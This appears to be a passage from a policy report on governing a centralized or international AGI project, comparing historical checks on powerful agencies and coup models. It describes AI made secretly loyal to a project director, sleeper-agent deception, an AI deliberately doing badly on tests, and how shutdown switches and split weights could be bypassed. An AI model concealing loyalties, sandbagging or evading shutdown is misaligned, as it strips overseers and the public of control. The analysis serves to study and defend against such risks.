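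Later developments have not changed this. On November 5 the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate prosecutions and lawsuits involving AI and deal with Clayton's group on the department's behalf (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*). AI developers have also committed $2.4 billion of computing to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in science, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). But access to computing does not by itself give the government a frontier model.

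Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, points to the Tennessee Valley Authority as a model for public control of computing and electricity. Congress created the TVA, a federal power body, after rejecting Henry Ford's bid to lease a government dam. Kim also mentions "golden shares", which would let a government veto a company's decisions without running the company. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution produces calls for central control, and that the United States should resist the current ones.

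### A safety board for a national project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) supposes that the US government has brought AGI development into a single project under its control, without taking a position on whether it should. The government might not have to buy the AI companies to do this. It could perhaps use the Defense Production Act to claim the chips and other resources that large training runs need, though people disagree about whether this would work without the support of Congress or the courts.

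A civilian board of technical experts would supervise the project. She suggests modeling their appointment on that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president chooses the members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. That board can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy may reject, but Congress would give the AGI board the power to forbid things.

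Technical staff would need the board's approval before the main training run, before the further training that follows it, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model gained access to more systems, data or computing power. Each time, they would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. If they couldn't, the project would have to stop there. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so she expects pauses.

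These approvals would need a supermajority. If the board had five members and required a two-thirds vote, any two members could block a new model. A president with three reliable allies on the board would still have to persuade a fourth member.

Stopping a training run would be much easier than starting one. Any technical employee could halt a run by telling a designated colleague. Keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order an immediate halt without asking anyone. He could not have a remote switch, because the data centres would be cut off from outside networks for security, so his order would go through the same designated employee. If that person refused, the president would have to send somebody to the data centre.

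Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to judge only whether training or using a model is technically safe. The board could stop the project but not decide how to negotiate with China afterwards. She acknowledges that the two questions are hard to separate, since fear of losing a race may affect how much risk the members accept. Her report leaves out the concentration of power, except to propose that a separate division prepare for an internal power grab.

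A model that reliably obeyed one person, and never did anything its developers had not intended, might pass every technical test. The board would then have no clear reason to refuse the model, even if that person was a president planning to ignore an election.

The design also predates *Trump v. Slaughter*. A board that can stop a government project presumably uses executive power, so a president could probably dismiss the members who voted to stop it. A purely advisory board might have better legal protection, but the president could ignore its advice.

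### An international authority with American control

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI, has proposed an authority owned by several countries. Its paper *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) calls this authority "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organization that began running communications satellites in the 1960s. The authority would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI. Members would agree that nobody could use more than 10²⁷ calculations to train a model without the authority's permission.

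The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are important to making chips. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that obeyed the limit on training, whether or not they joined, and the authority would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies could buy shares but not vote.

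| Decision | What it would need | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | More than half of the votes | The United States |
| Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it | Two thirds of the votes, and the consent of six founding members | The United States, or any four other founders |
| Decrypting the model weights | The consent of six founding members | Any four founders |

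The United States could make any ordinary decision alone. Forethought's lists of major decisions include choosing the AI company, enforcing the rules and amending the treaty, but not choosing the authority's director. If that counted as an ordinary decision, an American president could in effect appoint the person running the project.

The two-thirds rule also protects other members less than it seems to. Before the authority sold any of the final 23% of shares, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 percentage points allocated. If unsold shares didn't count, it would have 67.5% of the votes, enough to make major decisions alone. Only the requirement that six founders consent would prevent this, and the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits that requirement.

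Forethought also proposes physical safeguards in case the United States tried to take over after AGI existed. Half the computing would be outside the country, and leaders of all founding members would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model weights.

These safeguards resemble the locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe and have a similar weakness, because the people running a system may be able to disable its locks. American soldiers could occupy the data centres on American soil and disconnect the switches. Splitting the weights works well while a model is in storage, but the weights have to be usable somewhere when the model runs. The country hosting the data centre might then be able to copy the decrypted weights, unless the chips could hide them from their operators. Forethought proposes splitting the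 weights only if doing so proves technically feasible.

The main reason for such an authority is to give it a monopoly, at least for a while. A developer with no close competitor could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment without losing its lead. An international project would also limit any single country more than a purely American one would. But it would probably be slower and more bureaucratic, and more countries would have secrets to protect. Forethought prefers an international project only tentatively, partly because it might concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

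The treaty would also be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. If they failed to agree and the interim rules continued, the United States could keep its majority by rejecting every alternative, since an amendment would need two thirds of the votes.

### From running the AI to staying in charge

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. Its builders would have to decide whose instructions the AI should follow when its rules were unclear, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AGI then accelerated AI research enough, it would soon lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The project might then be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army quickly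 and stop anyone else from developing similar AI, and it would be up to the project whether to give power back.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how the people running a project might also escape their government's control. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse his orders. Someone whose AI systems were numerous and capable enough could do without them.

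The report illustrates this with an imaginary American project in 2030 under a director named Nathan Reeves. He replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then has them make every later system secretly loyal to him. Nobody outside the project has AI good enough to detect this loyalty, so the military buys drones and tanks that secretly obey Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

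An AGI project could make the United States far stronger than any rival without becoming independent of the US government, because the president might still be able to dismiss its director. To become independent, the authority running the project would have to withstand the politicians who set it up, and they would start out in control of the police, the army and the authority's buildings.

### Whom the AI obeys

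The argument assumes that someone can make AGI obey reliably. Researchers do not yet know how to do this for systems more intelligent than people. If they fail, the AI might take control, and the board's wishes would then hardly matter.

Even if they succeed, the board may not be in charge. Its members would vote on what the AI should do, but engineers or other AI systems would train it. Reeves is a project director who evades his supervisors. Forethought considers people like him the most likely source of secret loyalties, because they can give orders to the AI systems that build the next generation. A board could therefore lose control to its own director long before it could defy a president.

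The concern about hidden loyalties has some experimental basis. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal their real aims until they get a chance to act on them. So far this deception has been crude and easy to find, and inserting it secretly into a major model would be hard because many people would have to help. Both obstacles would shrink if AI did most of the development. Better detection might make up for this, but only if the auditors had full access to the project's training data and AI almost as good as the project's own.

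The Intelsat plan's draft treaty would limit what the board could choose. For example, it says that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person, which would rule out the simplest way of seizing control. But members could all agree that the AI must follow the law and still disagree, during a constitutional crisis, about what the law required.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

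The August 1991 coup against Gorbachev failed partly because soldiers would not attack the crowds, and LeMay's bombers needed crews willing to fly them. Advanced AI could change this dependence on willing staff more than any other factor in the argument, because no earlier agency could replace its whole staff with workers who would never refuse an order.

Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as a brain does. That would be more than enough to replace a research staff. But an authority with excellent AI programmers and no good robots would still need people to guard its buildings, replace broken equipment and keep the electricity on, and these people could stop work or let the police in. Forethought acknowledges that robots able to do all of this would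 require much more technical progress.

Automation might weaken the safeguards well before then. Hastings-Woodhouse's design lets any technical employee halt a training run, but this is useful only while the project still has such employees and they understand what they are watching. She proposes that the board limit how much of the research AI could take over. Forethought recommends that separate groups of people keep control of separate stages of development, even once AI could do everything. Both rules would slow the project, and politicians racing another country might agree to waive them.

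### How long a lead would last

A project can get further ahead even if its rivals never slow down. Suppose a leader and its closest rival follow the same path six months apart. If some measure of AI ability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as good. If progress speeds up until ability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as good.

Nobody knows whether progress will speed up like this. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in autumn 2026 that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves (Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). Forethought also describes a less dramatic possibility, in which bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up and governments cope with the results. The evidence from 2026 fits this second possibility better, at least for military work, since the Pentagon needed only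 about seven months to replace Claude.

A government could, however, create a lead by law. If it assigned all advanced AI development to one authority and banned everyone else from doing it, its politicians would have no domestic alternative even if the technology improved slowly. Forethought thinks centralization could give a project a lead of many years. So the objection that competitors will catch up is much weaker against an AGI authority than against a private company, unless the competitors are abroad.

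Foreign governments might also restrain the project by threatening war, or by refusing to supply chips or the machines that make them, until it shared its model weights. This pressure would be more effective against a purely American project, because an international one could include most of the countries that make the equipment. Withholding new chips would also take time to work, because a project with full data centres could keep improving its software on the chips it already had.

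Foreign rivals would also make the authority more valuable to its own politicians. A president who believed that China was three months behind would not think it safe to close the project for a year, and so would lack a good fallback. The director would know this and could demand a great deal without having anything like a decisive lead over China.

### Soldiers and electricity

Forethought thinks a private company is the developer least likely to become a world government, because its own government can monitor it and take it over by force. It says these constraints do not apply to a government-led project. That is true of the government as a whole, but the project's director would be in much the same position as the company's chief executive. The president could replace the director and, if the staff ignored the new one, send soldiers to occupy the data centres or cut off their electricity.

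This would probably work if politicians acted in time and the army obeyed them. But politicians might not notice the danger soon enough, because an AI loyal to the director could deliberately do badly on tests, and the army might have come to depend on the authority's systems. Forethought notes that some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions, because the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. An authority that could disable the rest of the military might not need to control most of it.

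Force could also fail because politicians might not dare to use it. If hospitals, banks and air defences all ran on the authority's AI, turning it off could do more harm than leaving a disobedient director in place. This could happen even without secret loyalties, robot soldiers or superintelligence, as long as the authority was the only supplier of something the country could no longer do without. A government could reduce this danger by paying for spare capacity elsewhere, but only if it did so before a dispute began.

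No single government could lawfully dismiss the whole board of an international authority, though each could presumably replace its own representative. But the United States would host half the computing and have by far the strongest army of any member, so an American president could seize the authority more easily than it could defy him.

A complete takeover by an AGI authority is therefore plausible only if its AI obeys the right people, works without human staff and improves very quickly, and the government reacts too late. All of these conditions are uncertain. A more limited independence, in which politicians tolerate a director they would like to dismiss, requires much less.

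### Protecting the AI from elected leaders

Elected leaders could misuse advanced AI too, in some ways more easily than bureaucrats, although the discussion so far has assumed that politicians should win. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president has exclusive use of the best hacking AI. When the legislature opposes him, he hacks the military's robots, disables some, uses the others to impose martial law, and disbands the legislature. In another, a head of state uses AI to design perfectly targeted election messages, watch the population and prosecute opponents selectively. His party wins by a landslide, and he gradually removes the remaining checks on his power.

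A president already commands the army and appoints the heads of agencies, so to seize power he would mainly need AI that can replace the people who would refuse an unlawful order, or help him bypass them. The director of an AGI authority would need AI that could defeat or paralyse a government. Misuse by a president might therefore become possible earlier, with less capable AI.

Elections may not prevent this. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by the military or a strong leader. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join an international AGI project.

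The case for insulating an AGI authority is that officials who can't lose their jobs for refusing might keep a president from turning the AI on his opponents, much as postal officials once refused to use the mails against Theodore Roosevelt's opponents. But voters couldn't remove those officials if they were wrong or misused the AI themselves. Hegseth made a similar objection when Anthropic kept its limits on military use, although Anthropic was only one of several suppliers.

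The strength of each case depends on what the officials can do. A board that can only forbid a step can't order the AI to keep its members in office, so insulating it is much safer than insulating a director who instructs the AI. The board could still, for example, hold up a model the country urgently needed until politicians gave it something in return. But politicians would keep the models it had already approved, which would be tolerable unless an enemy had something much better.

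Hastings-Woodhouse's board has this kind of limited power, but its job is the wrong one for restraining a president. It would have to judge whom a model obeys and what the president plans to do with it, as well as whether the model is technically safe. The first two are political questions, which AI experts have no special right to decide. Taking them on would make the board more useful as protection against a president, but would also make it harder to justify shielding the board from him.

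Forethought would prefer that nobody have exclusive access to advanced AI. It advises against a single project unless other dangers make one necessary. If a government sets one up anyway, it should prefer a partnership with private companies to nationalization, and let more than one organization sell access to the models. Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries should oversee the project. Representatives of all the major parties should know what the AI can do, and several independent suppliers should provide the military's AI. Both a president and a director would then have to deal with other people who have their own AI.

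This would be safer than trusting either of them, but every additional person with access to the best hacking AI might misuse it or let it leak. Forethought would therefore share such abilities first with the people who defend important computer systems, and would monitor how they used them. It also concedes that a single project could reduce other risks by ending the race between companies and making the model weights harder to steal.

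After *Slaughter*, it would be difficult to insulate an American AGI board from the president by law. The Supreme Court relied on the Federal Reserve's history to protect it, and an AGI board would have no such history. The court might still make an exception if it feared what a president would do with the AI, but it could as easily decide that the president must control something so powerful.

A treaty might give the power to refuse an American president to people he can't dismiss, which a statute could not do. Those people would be the governments of Japan, Germany and the other founding members. Their own voters could remove them, but Americans would have no vote on it.

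## Which political checks work against which kind of leverage

Politicians used or considered using at least one of the five checks against every body in the comparison below. A check worked if it changed what the body did or who ran it. It failed if politicians used it to little effect or did not dare to use it.

| Body | What it held | Checks that failed | Checks that worked | How the episode ended |
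|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reclamation Service, 1902–12 | More than $100 million and wide discretion | None | Budgets, oversight | Congress took control of its spending. |
| Post Office, 1891–1912 | Popularity with farmers and reformers | None clearly | Budgets | Congress paid for a national service, but years after officials first asked. |
| Pinchot's forest bureau, 1903–10 | A reputation for expertise, and a friendly president | Legislation, until 1907 | Legislation in 1907, dismissal in 1910 | Pinchot lost his post. The Forest Service kept the forests and the fees. |
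| Triborough Authority, 1934–68 | Tolls and contracts with lenders | Budgets, oversight | Reorganization, with the lenders' agreement | The state merged it into the MTA, and Moses became a consultant. |
| FBI under Hoover, 1924–72 | Files on politicians, and popularity | Dismissal, oversight | Almost none in his lifetime | Hoover died in office, and Congress later limited directors' terms. |
| US military, 1946–67 | Nuclear weapons, and the knowledge to plan their use | Oversight of war plans, the law on civilian custody | Dismissal, budgets, oversight of weapons in Europe | The military got every finished weapon. Civilians still chose its commanders. |
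| Oregon school boards, 1971–87 | The only proposal on the ballot, and the threat of closed schools | Budget votes | Legislation, by constitutional amendment | Boards lost much of their power to threaten voters. |
| ICC, 1981–86 | Licensing power, and members whom presidents could not remove | Oversight | Appointment | Licences fell to about a third of their earlier level. |
| FDA and CDC, since 2025 | Legal powers, expert staff, and reputations that had split by party | Oversight | Dismissal, and courts in the case of vaccines | The administration removed leaders and staff, but its vaccine panel stopped meeting. |
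| Anthropic, 2026 | AI that the military was using, and private customers | Dismissal (unavailable), wider sanctions | Buying elsewhere, the nearest thing to a budget cut | The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months. |

Most of these are well-known episodes of resistance, so they can't show how often each check works. But they indicate what each check needs to work.

### What each check needed

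Dismissal and appointment worked most often. A president can dismiss an official without anyone else's approval, and a new head takes over the legal powers of the old one. Dismissal didn't work against Hoover because presidents either valued him or hesitated to remove him, and nobody in government could dismiss the head of Anthropic.

When a dismissal succeeds, the agency keeps all its power, as the ICC and the FDA did. If a president replaced the director of an AGI authority, someone the president chose would control the AI, which would be a poor outcome if the president were the person most likely to misuse it.

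A budget cut works as a check only if the agency depends on the money and politicians can manage without the service. Both conditions held when Congress gave Wanamaker $10,000 instead of $6 million. Triborough failed the first because it did not depend on appropriations, and Oregon's schools failed the second because voters could not easily manage without them. An AGI authority that sold access to its models and ran essential services might meet neither condition.

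Legislation was slow, but it could change the circumstances that gave a body its leverage. Oregon's amendment made it less dangerous for voters to say no, and Rockefeller's merger changed Triborough's board but left the lenders' claim on the tolls intact. Such laws are hard to pass because a president who controls a powerful body through its head has little reason to sign a bill that weakens it.

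Hearings rarely achieved much by themselves. The ICC's committees never established why licences had fallen, and members of Congress who feared Hoover's files could not supervise him effectively. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did better with American nuclear weapons in Europe. It had its own experts, a right to information and legislative power, and it proposed a specific remedy that the president could order. Legislators overseeing an AGI authority would need all of this, along with AI good enough to test the authority's models.

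Courts mostly protected a body from politicians, or held one set of politicians to laws that another had passed. New York's highest court kept Triborough's files closed in 1961, and in 2026 judges blocked Kennedy's appointments and some of the sanctions on Anthropic. The courts' reasons had little to do with how much anyone needed the winning side. But judges depend on other people to enforce their rulings, and none of these cases shows what would happen if a body that controlled something vital ignored one.

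These results fit the distinction between the two kinds of leverage. Reputation did not protect Pinchot once Taft had dismissed him. But LeMay could ignore the required review of his war plans, and few people outside his command could have written alternatives.

### Models of agents who can resist punishment

Scholars of civil-military relations have studied this problem the longest, because any army can in principle overthrow its government. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites figures showing that coups caused more than two thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

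*Armed servants* (Feaver 2003) treats civilians as principals and officers as agents who either "work" or "shirk". Shirking includes exaggerating the cost of a mission to prevent it, even if the mission is foolish, because Feaver holds that in a democracy "civilians have the right to be wrong". Officers weigh what they would gain by shirking against the chance that civilians will notice and punish them. Civilians decide how closely to watch. They can inspect the work themselves, rely on the press and rival services to raise the alarm, or take a task away.

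*Agency Theory*, an article that applies Feaver's book to Africa, lists the punishments he considers: closer monitoring, loss of money or privileges, removal or retirement at a lower rank, military trials, and informal measures that range from a private rebuke to Stalin's purges.

In Feaver's model, civilians who discover shirking may decide that punishing it would hurt them too much, whereas most principal-agent models treat punishment as automatic once the principal discovers the shirking. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (2012), Bessner and Lorber compare two generals whom they regard as clearly insubordinate, MacArthur and Colin Powell. Truman dismissed MacArthur, but Powell finished his term as chairman of the Joint Chiefs even though he had scuttled Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly.

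Feaver still assumes that officers submit to the punishments civilians impose. He thinks this limits his theory to countries where the military already sees itself as the civilians' agent. *Agency Theory* disagrees, arguing that a weak government can get help from outside. In 1998, for example, southern African states intervened in Lesotho in response to a suspected coup. Such help is unreliable, though. The African Union punished Mauritania for a coup in 2005, but the coup stood.

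Feaver's assumption would fail for an AGI authority if its staff or its AI systems kept working for a director whom the government had dismissed. Foreign governments could help enforce the dismissal only if they controlled something the authority needed, such as new chips.

Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, model an army that will seize power if it would gain more from doing so than from serving. The government can keep the army loyal with high wages, provided that soldiers believe the wages will continue. Where conflict over public spending is too severe for anyone to believe this, the government keeps the army smaller than defence requires. This prevents a coup but leaves the government weaker against its enemies. McMahon and Slantchev object that coups never happen in this model, so it can't explain why real ones do.

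Keeping an AGI authority small would be harder than keeping an army small. A budget more or less determines how many soldiers and tanks an army has, but an AI project can become more capable on the same computers by improving its software. High pay may also fail to buy the director's loyalty if the director cares more about what the AI does than about money.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler picks a general and gives him resources. The general's strength, S, is his competence multiplied by those resources. The general then decides whether to attempt a coup, which succeeds with probability S/(S + 1), where the 1 represents the ruler's own guards. Whoever is in charge afterward faces an outside threat of size T, which the general defeats with probability S/(S + T).

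If he stays loyal and defeats the threat, he receives *b*, his share of the benefits under the present ruler. If he takes over and then defeats it, he receives 1. He receives nothing if he loses to either opponent, and attempting a coup costs him *c*. Comparing the two choices shows that he stays loyal when

T ≥ (S/c) × [S/(S + 1) − (b + c)]

McMahon and Slantchev draw their graphs with b = 0.25 and c = 0.3. With those values, a general with a strength of 4 stays loyal only if the threat is above about 3.3. If the threat is 1, loyalty is worth 0.20 to him and a coup is worth 0.34, so he rebels. If the threat is 4, loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup only 0.10, so he stays loyal. A greater threat makes a coup less attractive because he would have to face the same enemy once in power, and he may not survive.

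A serious threat therefore lets the ruler strengthen the army safely. If she knows how large the threat is, no coup occurs in the model. She chooses the most competent general available and gives him what the threat requires, or somewhat less if that much would tempt him to overthrow her. She faces a dilemma when only the general knows the size of the threat. If she prepares for a small one, he stays loyal but may be too weak, and if she prepares for a large one that turns out to be small, he has the means to overthrow her and little to fear afterwards.

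Studies have found fewer coups during wars and international crises, as this theory predicts. But the reason may be that soldiers at the front have fewer opportunities to plot, so the evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

An AGI authority could break several of the model's assumptions:

- **The ruler sets the general's strength and can see it.** An authority might grow stronger after politicians had approved its resources, and conceal how much.
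- **The outside threat stays large compared with the army.** With a strength of 20 instead of 4, the general would stay loyal only against a threat of about 27. An authority with decisive AI capability would by definition have no rival of that size.
- **A coup is costly to attempt.** With a strength of 4, reducing the cost from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the threat needed for loyalty from 3.3 to 18. An authority that needed few human accomplices might face a very low cost.

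Close foreign competition would give an AGI authority less reason to take over, because the authority would then have to face the foreign rival itself. But competition would also make politicians more afraid to shut the authority down.

The model also treats a coup as the only way to be disloyal. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that an army can also stand aside while a popular uprising or a rebellion removes the ruler. He thinks dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime and so have little reason to save the old one. An AGI authority whose staff expected to keep their jobs under any government could similarly stand aside or stop work, neither of which requires the strength to defeat anyone.

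### A worked example

This example and its numbers were invented for this report. Suppose replacing a board is worth 10 to the politicians who want it gone.

If the board has only reputational leverage, the order takes effect, but the politicians lose 6 in support. They are still 4 better off, so they act. With a more popular board they might lose 12, and then they would leave the board alone, at least until its popularity declined.

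If the board has only material leverage, the order takes effect with probability p, and the politicians gain 10. With probability 1 − p, the staff refuse it or the systems stop, and the politicians lose 30. The order's expected value is 10p − 30(1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than 0.75. In general, p has to exceed the loss from failure divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from success.

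Suppose p starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.05 a year as AI takes over more of the staff's work. The cost of failure may also rise, because more of the economy comes to depend on the board. The table shows what the order is worth each year, first with a fixed cost of 30 and then with a cost that grows by 15 a year.

| Year | p | Value if failure always costs 30 | Value if the cost grows by 15 a year |
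|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 2 | −7 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0 | −15 |
| 5 | 0.70 | −2 | −24.5 |

If the loss from removing the board stays fixed, the politicians will act in any of the first four years. If it grows with their dependence, they will act only in the first two. After that, they want the board gone just as much but do nothing, and an outsider who saw no conflict might conclude that the board was obedient.

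The politicians would also have to guess p. If they guessed 0.9 when it was really 0.7, they would give an order that was too likely to fail to be worth giving. If they guessed 0.7 when the staff were certain to obey, they would tolerate the board for no reason. A director therefore benefits from seeming harder to remove than he is, as Hoover did when politicians believed he had files that may not have existed.

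The gain from acting also matters. If the board were planning to seize power and stopping it was worth 200, politicians would be justified in risking a fixed loss of 30 from failure whenever the chance of success, p, was above about 0.13. Material leverage therefore best protects a board that politicians dislike but can tolerate.

### Bodies with both kinds of leverage

Most of the bodies in the comparison had both supporters and something that politicians needed or feared. Suppose, in the example, that the politicians lose 6 in support over a board whether or not their order succeeds, in the year when p is 0.85 and failure means a loss of 30. If the board had only its popularity or only its material leverage, the politicians would still come out 4 ahead. Because it has both, they would end up 2 worse off, so they don't act.

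This makes it hard to say which kind of leverage explains a case like Hoover's. The best evidence comes from people who lost one kind and kept the other, as Moses did when he kept control of Triborough for several years after his reputation collapsed.

Each kind of leverage can also produce the other. Newspapers kept Moses on the Triborough board in 1935, before it had collected any tolls, and the tolls later paid for the works that made him more famous. Rural delivery started as an experiment that nobody needed, but once farmers relied on it, closing the routes would have disrupted their lives. The FDA's veto and its reputation also strengthened each other.

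A reputation that at first loses politicians votes could eventually make their orders less likely to take effect. Employees who admire a director are more likely to refuse to accept his replacement, and soldiers may hesitate to occupy a laboratory that the public regards as its protector.

The contrast between the kinds of leverage helps show where a check might fail, but it does not sort agencies into two groups. The historical evidence is also much stronger for one side of the contrast, since no head of a public body in the comparison stayed in office after politicians had lawfully removed him. The closest precedents are smaller acts of defiance by people who kept their jobs, such as LeMay's refusal to submit his plans. The claim that a board could stay in power after being dismissed is a prediction about future AI, and the case for it has to rest on what the AI could do.

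### Rival providers

A second supplier helps because politicians lose less if the first one refuses. In the worked example, if a rival could take over quickly enough to reduce the loss after a failure from 30 to 5, the politicians would act whenever p was above a third.

Niskanen wanted competing bureaus mainly to keep costs down. In a 1969 article, the political scientist Martin Landau gave a broader defence of duplication. He cited an airliner that landed safely with a damaged rudder because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft. Landau also argued that agencies should try competing strategies separately and at the same time, since an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" has no way to detect its mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) applies this to the F-35 fighter. The Pentagon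 committed to one programme to save money, so it had nothing to compare the results with.

Duplicate suppliers or agencies help only if they don't fail together. Suppose two suppliers each have a 10% chance of refusing an order. If they decide independently, both refuse 1% of the time. If they run copies of the same model, and someone has given that model a hidden loyalty, both may refuse 10% of the time. A second AGI authority that had copied its AI from the first would be a poor safeguard.

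Agencies have aims of their own, unlike the machine parts to which Landau compared them. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) models a politician who decides how many agencies to give a task to, knowing that they may want different policies from hers. Duplication can help her when none of them shares her aims, but it helps less when even one has similar aims. Several agencies may then do worse than one, because each can leave the effort to the others. Duplication can also be unnecessary if she can take the task away from an agency.

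Ting's result about taking the task away is the most important for advanced AI. Congress did not need a second Reclamation Service, because it could take control of the first's spending. A second agency would be most valuable alongside an AGI authority that politicians did not dare to close. But the usual reasons for creating a single authority, such as ending a race and protecting model weights, are also reasons not to create a second.

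The cases support rivalry as a political check fairly well. Other companies could replace Claude, Agriculture's foresters could take over the forests, and the Navy's complaints alerted Eisenhower to problems in the 1960 war plan. But rivals may stop criticizing each other. According to the Cato Institute (2013), the Navy and the Air Force stopped disparaging each other's nuclear weapons once their competition faded in the 1960s.

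A rival also has to be able to do the work. Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, suggests reforming Congress to encourage duplication in designing programmes but discourage it in running them. This makes sense for ordinary services, where running everything twice is wasteful. It would not protect a government if an AI provider stopped running a power grid, because having a second design would not keep the grid running.

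Rivalry between armed bodies has worse side effects. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) used data from many countries and 16 case studies to examine rulers who balance the army with other security forces. Coups against these rulers were more likely to fail, mainly because some soldiers had a reason to resist. But coup attempts were no less common, and creating a new force made an attempt more likely in the following year. In an interview with Hamilton College, De Bruin said the strategy breeds resentment in the army and makes a coup attempt more likely to become a civil war.

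If AI authorities behaved like armies in this respect, a government would be safest creating two at the same time. Announcing a rival to an established authority would give the established authority's director a reason to act before the rival was ready.

### Divided physical control

Politicians can also try to raise p by making sure no group can run or withhold the system alone. Congress did this in 1946, when it gave the atomic bombs to the Atomic Energy Commission and left the aircraft with the military. The arrangement formally lasted about 20 years but weakened much earlier.

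One reason was that the AEC couldn't do its share of the work without military staff. Another was that presidents feared a surprise attack and wanted the weapons ready. People who wanted to reunite the parts could always point to an urgent danger, while the benefit of keeping them apart was harder to see.

Weapon locks, split model weights and shutdown switches work best against a thief or a single disloyal insider. They work against the organization that runs the system only if some people inside it answer to someone else and can do their part without the organization's help.

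Dividing control also gives more groups material leverage. Any group whose consent is needed can withhold it to get something it wants, as the government feared Anthropic might. Many vetoes may be tolerable for a power that should almost never be used, such as launching a nuclear attack, but they would let more people stop AI that keeps hospitals running.

A safer division of power lets different groups stop different things. For instance, a board that can forbid new training runs should not also be able to switch off models that the public already relies on. This division would not stop a director who already controlled a sufficiently dangerous model, so it has to be in place before such a model exists.

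### Acting before dependence sets in

In the worked example, the order is worth most in the first year. Politicians rarely want to use it then, because the body has done nothing wrong and seems harmless. La Guardia gave Moses his seat at Triborough without thinking it mattered much. The Pentagon issued its ultimatum to Anthropic when losing Claude would hurt the Pentagon most.

A limit that takes effect automatically can get around this reluctance, because nobody has to confront a powerful director to enforce it. Politicians may still waive the limit, as they did for Hoover and for Robert Mueller, but the director then needs somebody to defend the exception in public.

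Politicians would also learn something about p from regular turnover. If an AGI authority changed its director every few years, the government would find out whether the staff handed over passwords, followed new instructions and let the new director's own engineers examine the systems. It would be better to discover a refusal in a year when the loss from a failed handover was 30 than when it was 105. The test isn't perfect, because staff might cooperate only with successors they liked.

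The rule should end the director's term, not the authority's operations. If the authority closed every five years unless legislators renewed it, legislators would eventually be voting on whether to switch off services people needed, much as Oregon voters had to approve a tax or close the schools. A rule like Oregon's later safety net would let an AGI authority keep its existing models running, under staff who did not report to the director, while politicians decided whether to let it build another.
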